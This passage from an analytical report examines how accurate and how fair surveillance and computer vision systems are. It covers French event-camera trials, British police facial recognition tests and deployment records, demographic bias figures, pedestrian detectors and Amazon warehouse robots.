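The committee judged the operational value of the software "limited but real" and the number of interventions extremely low for the money and equipment involved. The software cost the four users about €0.9 million in total. SNCF's share was about €238,000, or €34,000 for each of its seven interventions, excluding staff costs. The cost per intervention is a poor guide to the price of permanent use, since much of the spending went into setting up a system for short events. It also leaves out the value of any accidents the software prevented. SNCF points out that a death on the Eurostar tracks could have stopped trains between Paris and London for hours.

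RATP reports 62 interventions based directly on alerts. According to the committee, operators referred these 62 cases for a further check, and only a few led to an intervention. The difference matters because the organisations using the software supplied nearly all the figures, sat on the committee and approved its findings on technical performance. They all wanted to keep the software. Their staff were more divided. Five of six SNCF video operators favoured more trials, while a Paris police officer called the software "perhaps the future, not the present".

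Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded in February 2025 that the results justified neither permanent use nor abandonment, and proposed a longer trial. They wanted to allow the software outside major events, in clearly defined places with serious security risks, and to let users choose and calibrate it more freely. They also asked for better training, clearer information for the public and a legal guarantee of the committee's independence. They argued that counting interventions is too narrow a measure, because an alert can also help an operator decide that nothing needs doing. That is reasonable, but the benefit is then hard to measure without comparing similar stations with and without the software, which the trial did not do.

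Parliament has since extended the trial twice. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group that opposes the technology, describes a first extension to 2027, which the government linked to the 2030 Winter Olympics, and a second to 2030 under article 50 of the RIPOST law. The Constitutional Council approved almost all of that law in the summer of 2026.

The new law also widens the trial by letting the police use the software around buildings and public places that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm, either permanently or in exceptional circumstances, even when no event is taking place. An authorisation can last three months instead of one, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists. The interior minister will decide which places qualify.

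La Quadrature du Net objects that parliament is making the surveillance permanent in small steps while still calling it an experiment, which gives the public no chance to refuse it. It says the authorities have interpreted "risk" so broadly that Taylor Swift concerts and ordinary football matches qualified, and it fears that renewals could make the surveillance almost continuous in any French city. The committee found no breach of civil liberties in how the users ran the trial, though it too warned that people might get used to such surveillance. The group's objection is about where the trial leads, so it would still apply even if the trial breached no civil liberties and every alert were correct.

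The committee found that staff had too little time to calibrate cameras for events of two or three days. Longer authorisations give them more time and allow tests in places without thousands of extra police, but they also bring the near-permanent use that the group fears. In September 2026, La Quadrature du Net noted that nobody yet knew which companies would supply the software or whether the evaluation committee would continue. Unless an independent body stages events and counts the misses, the trial could run until 2030 without anyone learning how many dangerous events the software fails to report.

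## How accurate is live facial recognition in the street?

The French law that let software look for dangerous events banned it from recognising faces. Several British police forces do scan faces, usually from a van parked in a shopping street, and more is known about what their software misses than about what the French systems miss. Researchers have put people's photographs on a list, sent those people past the cameras and counted how often the software failed to recognise them.

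### A test with known faces

In July and August 2022 researchers sent 401 people into the crowds at five police deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Most came from agencies that supply actors and extras, and the rest were police cadets under 18. The researchers asked each person to walk past the cameras ten times and scanned their badge each time, so they knew who had passed and when. The police watchlist on the day did not include these people. The researchers saved the video and later replayed it against their own watchlists.

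The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) used this video in its March 2026 test of Apollo 4, made by the Israeli company Corsight. NPL ran the video twice. In one run, the list held photographs of the 401 people and about 180,000 custody photographs of others, known as filler faces. A walk counted as a miss unless the software identified the right person. In the other run, the list held only filler faces, so any alert on one of the 401 was false.

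At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, Apollo 4 recognised the right person on 89% of nearly 4,000 walks. It raised seven false alerts, or one for every 570 walks. Police watchlists are much shorter than the 180,000 faces used in the test, so NPL scaled the false alert rate down in proportion to list length. That gives a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 faces listed and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800. Both figures are calculated from the same seven alerts, but they are well below the limit of 1 in 1,000 that College of Policing guidance suggests for most deployments.

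The true positive identification rate (TPIR) ranged from 84% on Oxford Street on 7 July to 93% at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July. A week after the 84% result, the rate on Oxford Street was 91%. Different people walked on different days, which explains some of the variation, but site conditions probably explain some too.

The test conditions also made recognition easier. All five days were bright and sunny, and the researchers told the walkers not to look down at their phones as they approached. The photographs on the list were taken on the same day as the walks, whereas a wanted person's custody picture may be years old. The 89% is therefore probably near the upper end of what a police force can expect.

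Mansfield (2023) had already run the same footage through NeoFace for NPL's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using NeoFace, which is made by the Japanese company NEC. At a threshold of 0.6, it also recognised 89% of listed people (TPIR), and it raised a false alert for one passer-by in 6,000 (FPIR) with 10,000 faces listed. With 18,000 faces that would be about one in 3,300, worse than Apollo 4, but the difference amounts to only a few false alerts in the test. The larger improvement came before 2022. Earlier versions of NeoFace recognised 72% of listed people and raised a false alert for one passer-by in 1,000, with only 2,000 to 4,000 faces listed. With 3,000 faces listed, the version Mansfield tested would raise one for about every 20,000 passers-by.

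NeoFace did worst with people under 20, recognising them 83% of the time. The under-18s all came on the busiest day, when taller people in the crowd hid some of them from the cameras.

### Seven false alerts on three people

NPL also compared groups of people. The figures below are for the full list of 180,000, so the false positive rates are about ten times those for a list of 18,000.

| Group | TPIR at 50 | TPIR at 55 | TPIR at 63 | FPIR at 50 | FPIR at 55 | FPIR at 63 |
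|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 92% | 89% | 83% | 0.52% | 0.17% | 0 |
| Asian | 93% | 91% | 85% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0 |
| Black | 93% | 91% | 84% | 1.71% | 0.54% | 0 |
| White | 90% | 88% | 81% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black women | 91% | 88% | 81% | 2.67% | 0.83% | 0 |
| Black men | 96% | 94% | 87% | 0.59% | 0.20% | 0 |

At threshold 50, the software raised 21 false alerts on ten people, and the differences between groups were statistically significant. With 18,000 faces on the watchlist, about one Black woman in 375 would trigger a false alert. That breaches the guidance, so NPL judged the software "not equitable" at this setting. With 1,800 faces, the figure would be one in 3,750, and the software passed at the same threshold. A shorter watchlist lowers everyone's risk but does not change the ratio between groups.

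At threshold 55 the differences between groups were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced gaps this large even if the groups ran the same risk. Only three people had false alerts at this setting. By calculation from the published averages, one Black woman set off five of the seven alerts, and a Black man and an Asian man set off one each. If all 401 people had run the same risk, all three would still have come from outside the white group about one time in five. The result is compatible with equal treatment, but it is just as compatible with the clear gap found at threshold 50, and the groups come in the same order at both settings. Showing that the gap had closed would take a much larger test.

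At threshold 63 there were no false alerts to compare. *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, a summary for police forces from Science & Technology in Policing, reports that the differences at 55 and 63 were not significant. It lists 50 as a tested threshold but omits the result.

### A tiny rate and a large share

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera running Apollo 4 at threshold 55, and 20 of them are on the 18,000-person watchlist.

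correct alerts = 20 × 0.89 ≈ 18

false alerts = 99,980 × 0.00017 ≈ 17

Almost half the alerts are wrong, although the software wrongly flags only 0.017% of people who are not on the watchlist. The rate per face scanned looks tiny because, as with number plates in Bavaria, nearly everyone who passes is of no interest to the police.

Shortening the list greatly reduces the number of false alerts, but each alert is as likely to be wrong as before unless the people listed are more likely to pass the camera. If the force lists 1,800 people instead and only two of them pass, it can expect 1.8 correct alerts and 1.7 false ones. If the 1,800 all had some known link to the area and 10 of them passed, there would be about nine correct alerts and 1.7 false ones, so only 16% of alerts would be wrong.

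The police guidance is loose. In the same example, a false alert rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alerts alongside the 18 correct ones, so 85% of the alerts would be wrong.

The British Transport Police, who cover the railways, provided an extreme case when they tried the technology at London stations in 2026. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology, reports that by June the force had scanned over 330,000 faces and had one alert, which was false. The false alert rate was excellent, at 0.0003% of faces scanned, even though every alert was wrong. *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026) reports that the trial ended after more than half a million faces, with still only one false alert and no arrests.

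### What the deployment records show

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes figures for every deployment. Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 between 6 January and 16 October, each with a watchlist of roughly 15,000 to 19,000 faces. The table shows its totals alongside two smaller records.

| Force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, January to October 2026 | 4.65 million | About 2,880 | 17 | About 1,500 |
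| Greater Manchester Police, five city-centre deployments | 114,000 | 55 | 0 | 14 |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Manchester figures are from Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) and cover 12 December 2025 to 9 January 2026.

In London about one alert in 170 was false, a far smaller share than in the worked example, mainly because the Met runs NeoFace at a threshold of 0.64. Mansfield found no false alerts at or above that setting, even with 178,000 filler faces. People on the watchlist also turned up more often than in the example, with about 62 correct alerts per 100,000 faces. The Met counts about 50 unconfirmed alerts as true, but even if all of them were false, only 2.3% of alerts would be wrong.

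The share of alerts that are wrong can be much higher on a single day. On 3 August the cameras on Cricklewood Broadway scanned 3,500 people and raised six alerts, one of them false. The Met records this as a false alert rate of 0.028%, which is a share of the people scanned, but 17% of that day's alerts were wrong.

The local news site South East Londoner calculates from the Met's records that the share fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

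The 17 false alerts in 4.65 million faces are strong evidence that the system seldom flags the wrong person at this setting. These records don't include wanted people who walked past without an alert, so they can't be used to calculate the system's TPIR. The Met's strict threshold increases the number of people missed.

A handful of false alerts is too few to show which groups they affect most. According to BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's report for September 2024 to September 2025 involved Black people. The Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the faces scanned belonged to Black people. If the share was 40%, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about one time in 80, compared with one time in six if it was 60%.

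### The pause in Essex

Essex Police used Corsight's software in 77 deployments, the last on 26 August 2025, and then paused its use. The pause became public in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published an audit of the force. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) attributes the pause to "potential accuracy and bias risks".

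A University of Cambridge study revealed those risks. According to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*, the researchers recruited nearly 200 people to walk past the cameras during a real deployment. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that at the force's threshold of 55 the system recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, while false identifications were extremely rare. It recognised men more often than women, and Black participants more often than those of other ethnic groups. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the difference for Black participants was significant.

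The bias here was in the correct alerts. If two equally wanted people walk past the van, the police should have the same chance of finding either. NPL also found a difference in this direction for Apollo 4, with a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 94% for Black men and 86% for white men at threshold 55, though it was not statistically significant.

The gap between 50.7% and 89% matters more for predicting how the system will perform in use. The force has updated its software since the study, so the two tests may have covered different versions. Differences in the cameras, the list photographs or the way people walked could also explain the gap. With a TPIR of 50.7%, the camera in the worked example would find 10 of the 20 listed people instead of 18, and 63% of its alerts would be wrong.

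Essex had also taken its threshold from a different product. Biometric Update reports that the force's impact assessment promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false alerts even across groups, and Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from NPL's test of NeoFace. Each maker's scores have their own scale, so a safe threshold for one product can't be assumed safe for another. Big Brother Watch also said Essex had deployed a system it had not tested, which is partly fair. A later assessment by Essex Police (2026) lists US government test results for Corsight's software, but Corsight had supplied them during the purchase.

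The ICO told Essex Police to reduce the risks before any further deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026) reports that by 20 March 2026 the force had revised its policies and updated the software, and was ready to resume. The force believes the update corrected the bias. The most direct way to check would be to repeat the Cambridge walk with the new version. In late October the force's vans were scanning faces in Basildon and Southend, according to *Suffolk Constabulary will deploy live…* (2026) in Crow's Nest, a newsletter on surveillance.

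### The police case, the critics' case and the court

The police argue that the technology finds dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, cites more than 2,100 arrests, including people wanted for rape, domestic abuse and child sexual offences, and just 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in the previous year. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) adds that more than 1,000 of the first 1,400 people arrested were charged or cautioned. These figures do not show how many of the same people the police would have found anyway.

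The government also credits the cameras with reducing crime. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and that the Met reported a 10.5% fall in crime in the area from the previous year. Without a similar area that had no cameras for comparison, nobody can say how much of the fall the cameras caused. In Essex, the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments, according to Big Brother Watch.

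Critics raise two objections that better software would not resolve. The main one is that scanning treats everyone in the street as a suspect. The Met scanned about 3,100 faces for each arrest in 2026. Crow's Nest, citing the BBC, reports that Suffolk police scanned 80,000 faces in August and made four arrests. Big Brother Watch (2025) also objects that most people the Met's cameras flag are not wanted for arrest. The police may list people for other reasons, such as checking that they are obeying a court order. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them. The Home Office presents this as a success, but a critic could describe it as 79 stops of people who had done nothing new.

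Garbett (2026), a member of the London Assembly, argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that Parliament has passed no specific law authorising the technology, and that the Met acknowledges this.

The courts considered the Met's policy in 2026, in a case brought by Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, and Shaun Thompson, a community worker. According to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, the software had mistaken Thompson for his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him in central London and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. South East Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes although he showed them several identity documents. Confusing two brothers is an understandable error for software, but the officers should have let Thompson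 go once they saw his documents.

On 21 April 2026 the High Court ruled that the police's policy on live facial recognition was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, as Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*. The ruling is about how well the policy limits officers' discretion, so it does not establish how accurate the software is. The judges said the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Page argues that the narrow challenge left significant questions open. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported on the day of the ruling that the claimants were set to appeal.

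In November 2026 the government promised a specific law that would let forces use the cameras only when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area. This could also improve accuracy if forces applied the rule to each name on the list as well as to the choice of street, because more of the people listed would walk past the cameras and a smaller share of the alerts would be wrong.

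## Do the errors fall more on some people than on others?

A camera system can make more mistakes about one group of people than another because its model is less accurate for that group, or because the operator has set the threshold at a level where the difference shows. Even a model that is equally accurate for every group produces unequal errors if one group makes up a large part of the watchlist or hot list, or if the cameras are mainly in the districts where its members live. Better software reduces only the errors that come from the model.

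### Equal software, unequal alerts

A hypothetical city has 100,000 people in group A and 100,000 in group B. Its face-matching software has the same false match rate for both groups, one in ten million, and confuses people only with others of their own group. The last assumption is close to reality, as the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) found that most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the picture. The police have put more people from group B on their watchlist, and their camera vans stop mostly where group B lives.

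| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Faces on the watchlist | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| False alerts per 10,000 passages | 4 | 6 |
| Passages scanned | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| False alerts | 8 | 36 |

Group B gets 4.5 times as many false alerts. The list accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the vans for a factor of 3. A laboratory test of the software would detect neither effect. Comparing false alerts per passage would show the effect of the list but not that of the vans, because this rate is divided by the number of faces scanned.

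Even when the software has the same error rates for two groups, its alerts can be less reliable for one of them. Suppose that in both groups it recognises 90% of wanted people and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others, but one passer-by in 1,000 is wanted in group A and one in 10,000 in group B. Then 64% of the alerts on group A are correct, compared with 15% of those on group B. An operator could make the alerts equally reliable only by setting different thresholds for the two groups, and then the error rates would differ.

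NPL calls a system equitable if there is no difference between groups, if the difference is not statistically significant, or if it has no practical consequence for the people concerned. The second condition is easier to meet in a small test. Apollo 4, whose test was small, met it at thresholds 55 and 63.

The way police use facial recognition also exposes some people to it more than others. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports that the Home Office is paying for 40 more vans, bringing the total to 50, to catch violent and sexual offenders in "high crime areas". This is a sensible way to find more wanted people per face scanned, but it also exposes innocent residents of those areas to more false alerts. Officers in South Wales choose whose faces to check with their phones. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest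 Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), 24% of the people they selected in 2025 were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 7% of the population. City-centre patrols may meet a different mix of people from the resident population, but changing the software would not change whom officers choose to check.

In the United States, regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition in its stores. They noted higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The cause could have been the model, the pictures on the chain's watchlist, or both. Plate readers do not analyze the driver, but if a city puts most of them in one district, most of the wrong alerts will occur there.

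### The Police National Database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. British forces run about 25,000 face searches a month on it, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test described below. An officer submits a picture from a security camera, phone or doorbell, and the software returns a list of similar faces. The software is version 5.5 of a program by the German company Cognitec. An error usually affects somebody in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the picture.

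NPL tested the program on photographs of the 401 volunteers who had also walked past the street cameras in 2022, using a list of about 180,000 custody pictures. Without a threshold, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. NPL then ran 3,914 searches for people whose photographs it had left off the list, so any face returned was a false match. The table shows the share of these searches that returned at least one face above the threshold (the FPIR).

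| Group | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Women | 41.7% | 18.7% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Men | 23.2% | 7.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0 |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0 |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
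| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0 |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0 |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Aged 12–20 | 33.8% | 13.5% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Aged 21–29 | 44.5% | 20.0% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| Aged 30–41 | 36.9% | 15.2% | 2.2% | 0 |
| Aged 42–76 | 15.7% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.90, no search returned a wrong face, but the program found only 91.9% of the people who were on the list. The inequality was now in how often it missed people, as it found 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black volunteers.

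The size of the gap depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. As the program's setting rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the difference in error rates between Black and white people shrinks from 39 percentage points to 5, while the ratio grows from about 4 to more than 100. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the program wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as white women at certain settings. That figure compares the rates at 0.80, which were 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. The 0.1% probably comes from a single search out of about 800, so one more false match among white women would have halved the ratio, but the gap itself is far too large to be chance.

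The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the program finds more than 99% of people who are in the database. In NPL's test it reached 99% only at settings of 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are plain. The Home Office nevertheless describes the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". The real database is also about 100 times as large as the list NPL used, so each search has many more chances of a wrong match.

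NPL points out that the choice of people to search for can matter more than the program's bias. This holds when there is no threshold. With equal numbers of searches for each group, the wrong top candidates were spread fairly evenly, from 13% white men to 20% Black women. If searches followed arrest figures, 47% of the wrong top candidates would be white men. The program's bias is much clearer at a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of searches, 37% of the wrong candidates at that threshold were Black women and 4% were white men. If searches followed arrest figures, Black women would be 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the wrong candidates, and white men would be 69% of the people searched for but 29% of the wrong candidates. NPL's list held equal numbers from each group, so the shares would differ with the real database.

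### One month at a higher threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. According to Wilding and Boffey, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council and the Home Office have refused to say what threshold is now in use.

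Whether the forces had a good case depends on how many of the lost candidates were the right people. Judging by NPL's figures, few probably were. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 lowers the share of listed people found only from 99.8% to 97.4%, while the share of searches that return a wrong face falls from 33% to 0.2%. But NPL used good photographs with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A blurred security camera still scores lower even against the right person, so a strict threshold would reject more correct matches in real cases.

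Evidence from Scotland weakens the forces' case. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive results (2%) from 4,006 searches that Police Scotland ran on the national database and a separate database of child abuse images. If other forces had similar success, most of the possible matches that disappeared in 2024 would not have led to a positive result. Rerunning the same old searches at both thresholds and counting the confirmed identifications would settle the question.

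The regulator, the ICO, was not told either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and had asked for "urgent clarity". The association of police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design" (APCC, 2025). By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned because of a wrong match.

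### The replacement, and what the best algorithms prove

The Home Office has bought a new program from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of it on the same photographs. No wrong face scored above 3,051 and no right face scored below 3,981, so any threshold between those scores would produce no errors for any group in this test.

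Differences reappear outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, 9.1% of searches for Black women returned a wrong face, compared with 3.2% for white women, though only the differences by age were statistically significant. At a threshold of 7,727, the program found 97% of Asian, 95% of white and 93% of Black volunteers, a statistically significant difference. The new program is still much fairer than the old one at a similar overall error rate. When it returned a wrong face in 2.0% of all searches, the rate was 2.4% for Black people and 1.5% for white people. The old program, made by Cognitec, had an overall rate of 2.7%, with 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for white people.

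Defenders of face recognition say that the best current algorithms show negligible differences between groups. The Idemia test gives them some support, with no false matches in 3,914 searches of a list of 180,000 pictures, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.08%. If that rate rose in proportion to the length of the list, up to 8% of searches on 19 million pictures would return a wrong face. The real figure is probably far lower, because false matches quickly became rarer as the threshold rose, but a test with 401 volunteers and a list of this size cannot establish that.

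A highly ranked system can also make more errors on some groups than on others. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a software vendor, cites Federation of American Scientists figures on the top-performing system of March 2025, which had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The ratio compares extreme groups and does not show how common the errors are. To take an invented rate, if the system wrongly matched one in ten million of these men, it would wrongly match about one in 28,000 of these women.

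The reply also leaves out systems that police still use. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes Cognitec's own claim that upgrades since version 5.5, up to the current 5.9, have greatly reduced the bias, but the police had not installed them. For live cameras, Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported in 2023 that an older NPL test of NEC's NeoFace found a statistically significant imbalance against Black people at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56. The Met's threshold of 0.64 avoids this imbalance, but another force could choose a lower threshold.

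According to Bot Mutiny, the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported in November 2026 that the algorithm used to search old images was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This suggests that the forces were still using the Cognitec program when the inspectors visited. Inspectors also found officers submitting blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which NPL had excluded from its tests. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That is more than the 56% recorded before the brief change in 2024, so the threshold has probably not gone back up.

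The Idemia program alone will not prevent a repeat of the 2024 dispute. In its *Summary* (2025) of the test, the Home Office promises to monitor fairness in use, but leaves later changes to the settings to the police as "a matter of operational policy". Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to enforce standards, which could check such changes if Parliament creates it.

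### Pedestrians and vehicles that detectors miss

Traffic software and driverless cars only have to detect that a person is there, and the dangerous error is missing someone. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, sorted pedestrians in a large American collection of driving images by skin tone. The detectors of that time were about five percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin, and neither nighttime conditions nor partly hidden bodies explained the gap.

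Age made a larger difference in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a study by Li, Chen and colleagues first published in 2023. The eight detectors tested missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults, and at night they missed women more often than men. Both studies are too old to describe particular products today. The gap for children probably remains, because a child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance and current products still miss small objects, as DataFromSky did with motorcycles in Split. The effect of skin tone has no such simple cause, so better overall accuracy is not evidence that this gap has closed.

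Wheelchair users are rare in training pictures. COCO, the image collection used to train many off-the-shelf detectors, has 80 object classes, including skateboards but not wheelchairs. A detector may still report a wheelchair user as a person, but a crossing that gives slow walkers more time needs it to do so every time. Adding pictures of wheelchair users may not be enough. Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian researcher in inclusive design, has described showing models for automated vehicles a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models would have driven into her, and after training on more wheelchair users their output was the same, with greater confidence, presumably because most wheelchairs move the other way. This is one person's account of models in development, but it shows how a model that learns what is typical can fail people who move or behave unusually. The French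 station software had a similar fault when it mistook homeless people sitting still for abandoned luggage.

Vehicles can be rare in the training data too. COCO has no class for the auto-rickshaw, a three-wheeled taxi common in South Asian cities, so a detector trained only on COCO will either label it as a car, truck or motorcycle or miss it. *IDD* (Varma and colleagues, 2019) labelled about 10,000 pictures of Indian roads and found that the methods then in use scored much lower on them than on Cityscapes, a standard collection from mostly German cities. Some of the drop may come from Indian streets being harder to interpret rather than from unfamiliar training data. Local pictures help only if they include enough of the rare road users, and Istanbul's collection had very few bicycles.

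## How reliable is computer vision in warehouses and ports?

Computer vision has an easier task in warehouses and ports than on streets, because the operator usually has a list of what should be there. On a street, a detector may encounter a wheelchair or an auto-rickshaw that its makers never planned for. Warehouse operators record what they put in each container, and port operators know which lorries to expect at the gate and which boxes they should be carrying. The software often only has to decide which of a few expected objects it is looking at, and checking its answer against the list catches many of its mistakes.

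### Barcodes, labels and product photographs

The simplest way to identify a parcel is to read its barcode. Software finds the barcode in the image, straightens it and converts the widths of the bars into digits. The 18-digit number on many pallet labels ends in a check digit, so a smudged barcode usually gives no reading instead of a wrong one. Printed addresses have no check digit. *Literature Review* (2023), a survey of computer vision in transport and warehousing, cites a 2019 label reader that read 94.7% of barcodes and 93.6% of addresses correctly on labels rotated by up to 20 degrees. These are old results from one research system, and an operator can do better by filming the parcel from several sides.

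Robots can't always see a product's barcode in a bin, so they also need to recognise products by appearance. *ARMBench* (Mitash, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains pictures of more than 235,000 picks by a robot in an Amazon warehouse, covering over 190,000 products. The robot used a vacuum gripper to lift one object at a time out of a mixed container and put it on a tray. For each pick, the software compared the object with older photographs of everything on the container's list. The better of two methods ranked the right product first in 77.2% of cases before the lift, and in 79.5% when it also had pictures taken from the side during the move.

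The researchers then removed the photographs of the picked product in a fifth of the cases, to imitate goods that are new to the warehouse. The score fell from 79.5% to 63.6%, which is exactly four-fifths of its former value. The software was therefore as good as before on products it had pictures of, but for every new one it put forward a wrong product. To prevent this, it needs a way to decline. Mitash and colleagues compared the scores of the two best candidates, c₁ and c₂:

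confidence = 1 − c₂ / c₁

If a system's two best product matches score 0.6 and 0.3, its confidence is 0.5, which is the gap between the scores divided by the higher one. If they score 0.6 and 0.57, as can happen with two flavours of the same coffee, the confidence is only 0.05 and the system should ask for a barcode scan.

### A robot that fills shelves

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon robot that puts goods into storage, a task Amazon's staff do by hand more than 14 billion times a year. The goods go into fabric bookcases divided into bins, with elastic bands across the front to stop items from falling out when mobile robots move the bookcases.

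1. A person takes each item out of a plastic tote, checks it for damage, sets aside liquids and other things the robot can't handle, and puts the rest on a conveyor. One person feeds three robots.
2. The conveyor delivers the item to a rack with 32 slots, which gives the robot a choice of shapes and sizes.
3. When a bookcase arrives, pairs of cameras photograph it. The software estimates depth, outlines the items behind the bands and predicts how much room each bin would have if the robot pushed its contents together.
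4. The software chooses an item, a bin and a movement, weighing the chance of success against the time it would take.
5. One arm turns the item to fit, a second device pulls the bands aside, and the main gripper slides a thin metal plank into the bin to push the contents along if necessary.
6. Small conveyor belts in the gripper's jaws push the item in. If the robot's sensors detect too little room, it keeps the item and returns it to the rack.

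Human observers checked the outcome of 100,000 attempts.

| Outcome | All attempts | Into free space | After pushing items aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item stowed | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Item returned to the rack | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Defect | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

In most defects, an item fell on the floor, which happened in 3.8% of all attempts. The robot damaged something in 0.24% of attempts, and the other defects were mostly items or bands left in a bad position.

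The cameras cause some of these failures. Estimates of free space from pictures alone averaged 36 millimetres too small, with a standard deviation of 40 millimetres. When the robot also used what it had felt while pushing the contents of the same bin, the average error almost vanished, but the standard deviation fell only to 34 millimetres, more than the thickness of many books. In 4.8% of attempts the robot did not pull the bands completely clear, and those attempts caused 19% of the drops.

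In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor and a design target of 300. In a separate test, a model trained on past attempts to predict the risk of each choice raised the rate by about 7%. One person feeds three robots and so handles about 670 items an hour, nearly three times as many as somebody stowing by hand. The saving is smaller in practice because people also have to deal with the failures. At these rates each robot drops about ten items an hour and damages one every hour and a half. The tally of outcomes has no category for jams and restarts, so it doesn't show how often people had to get a robot going again.

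### Picking from a cluttered bin

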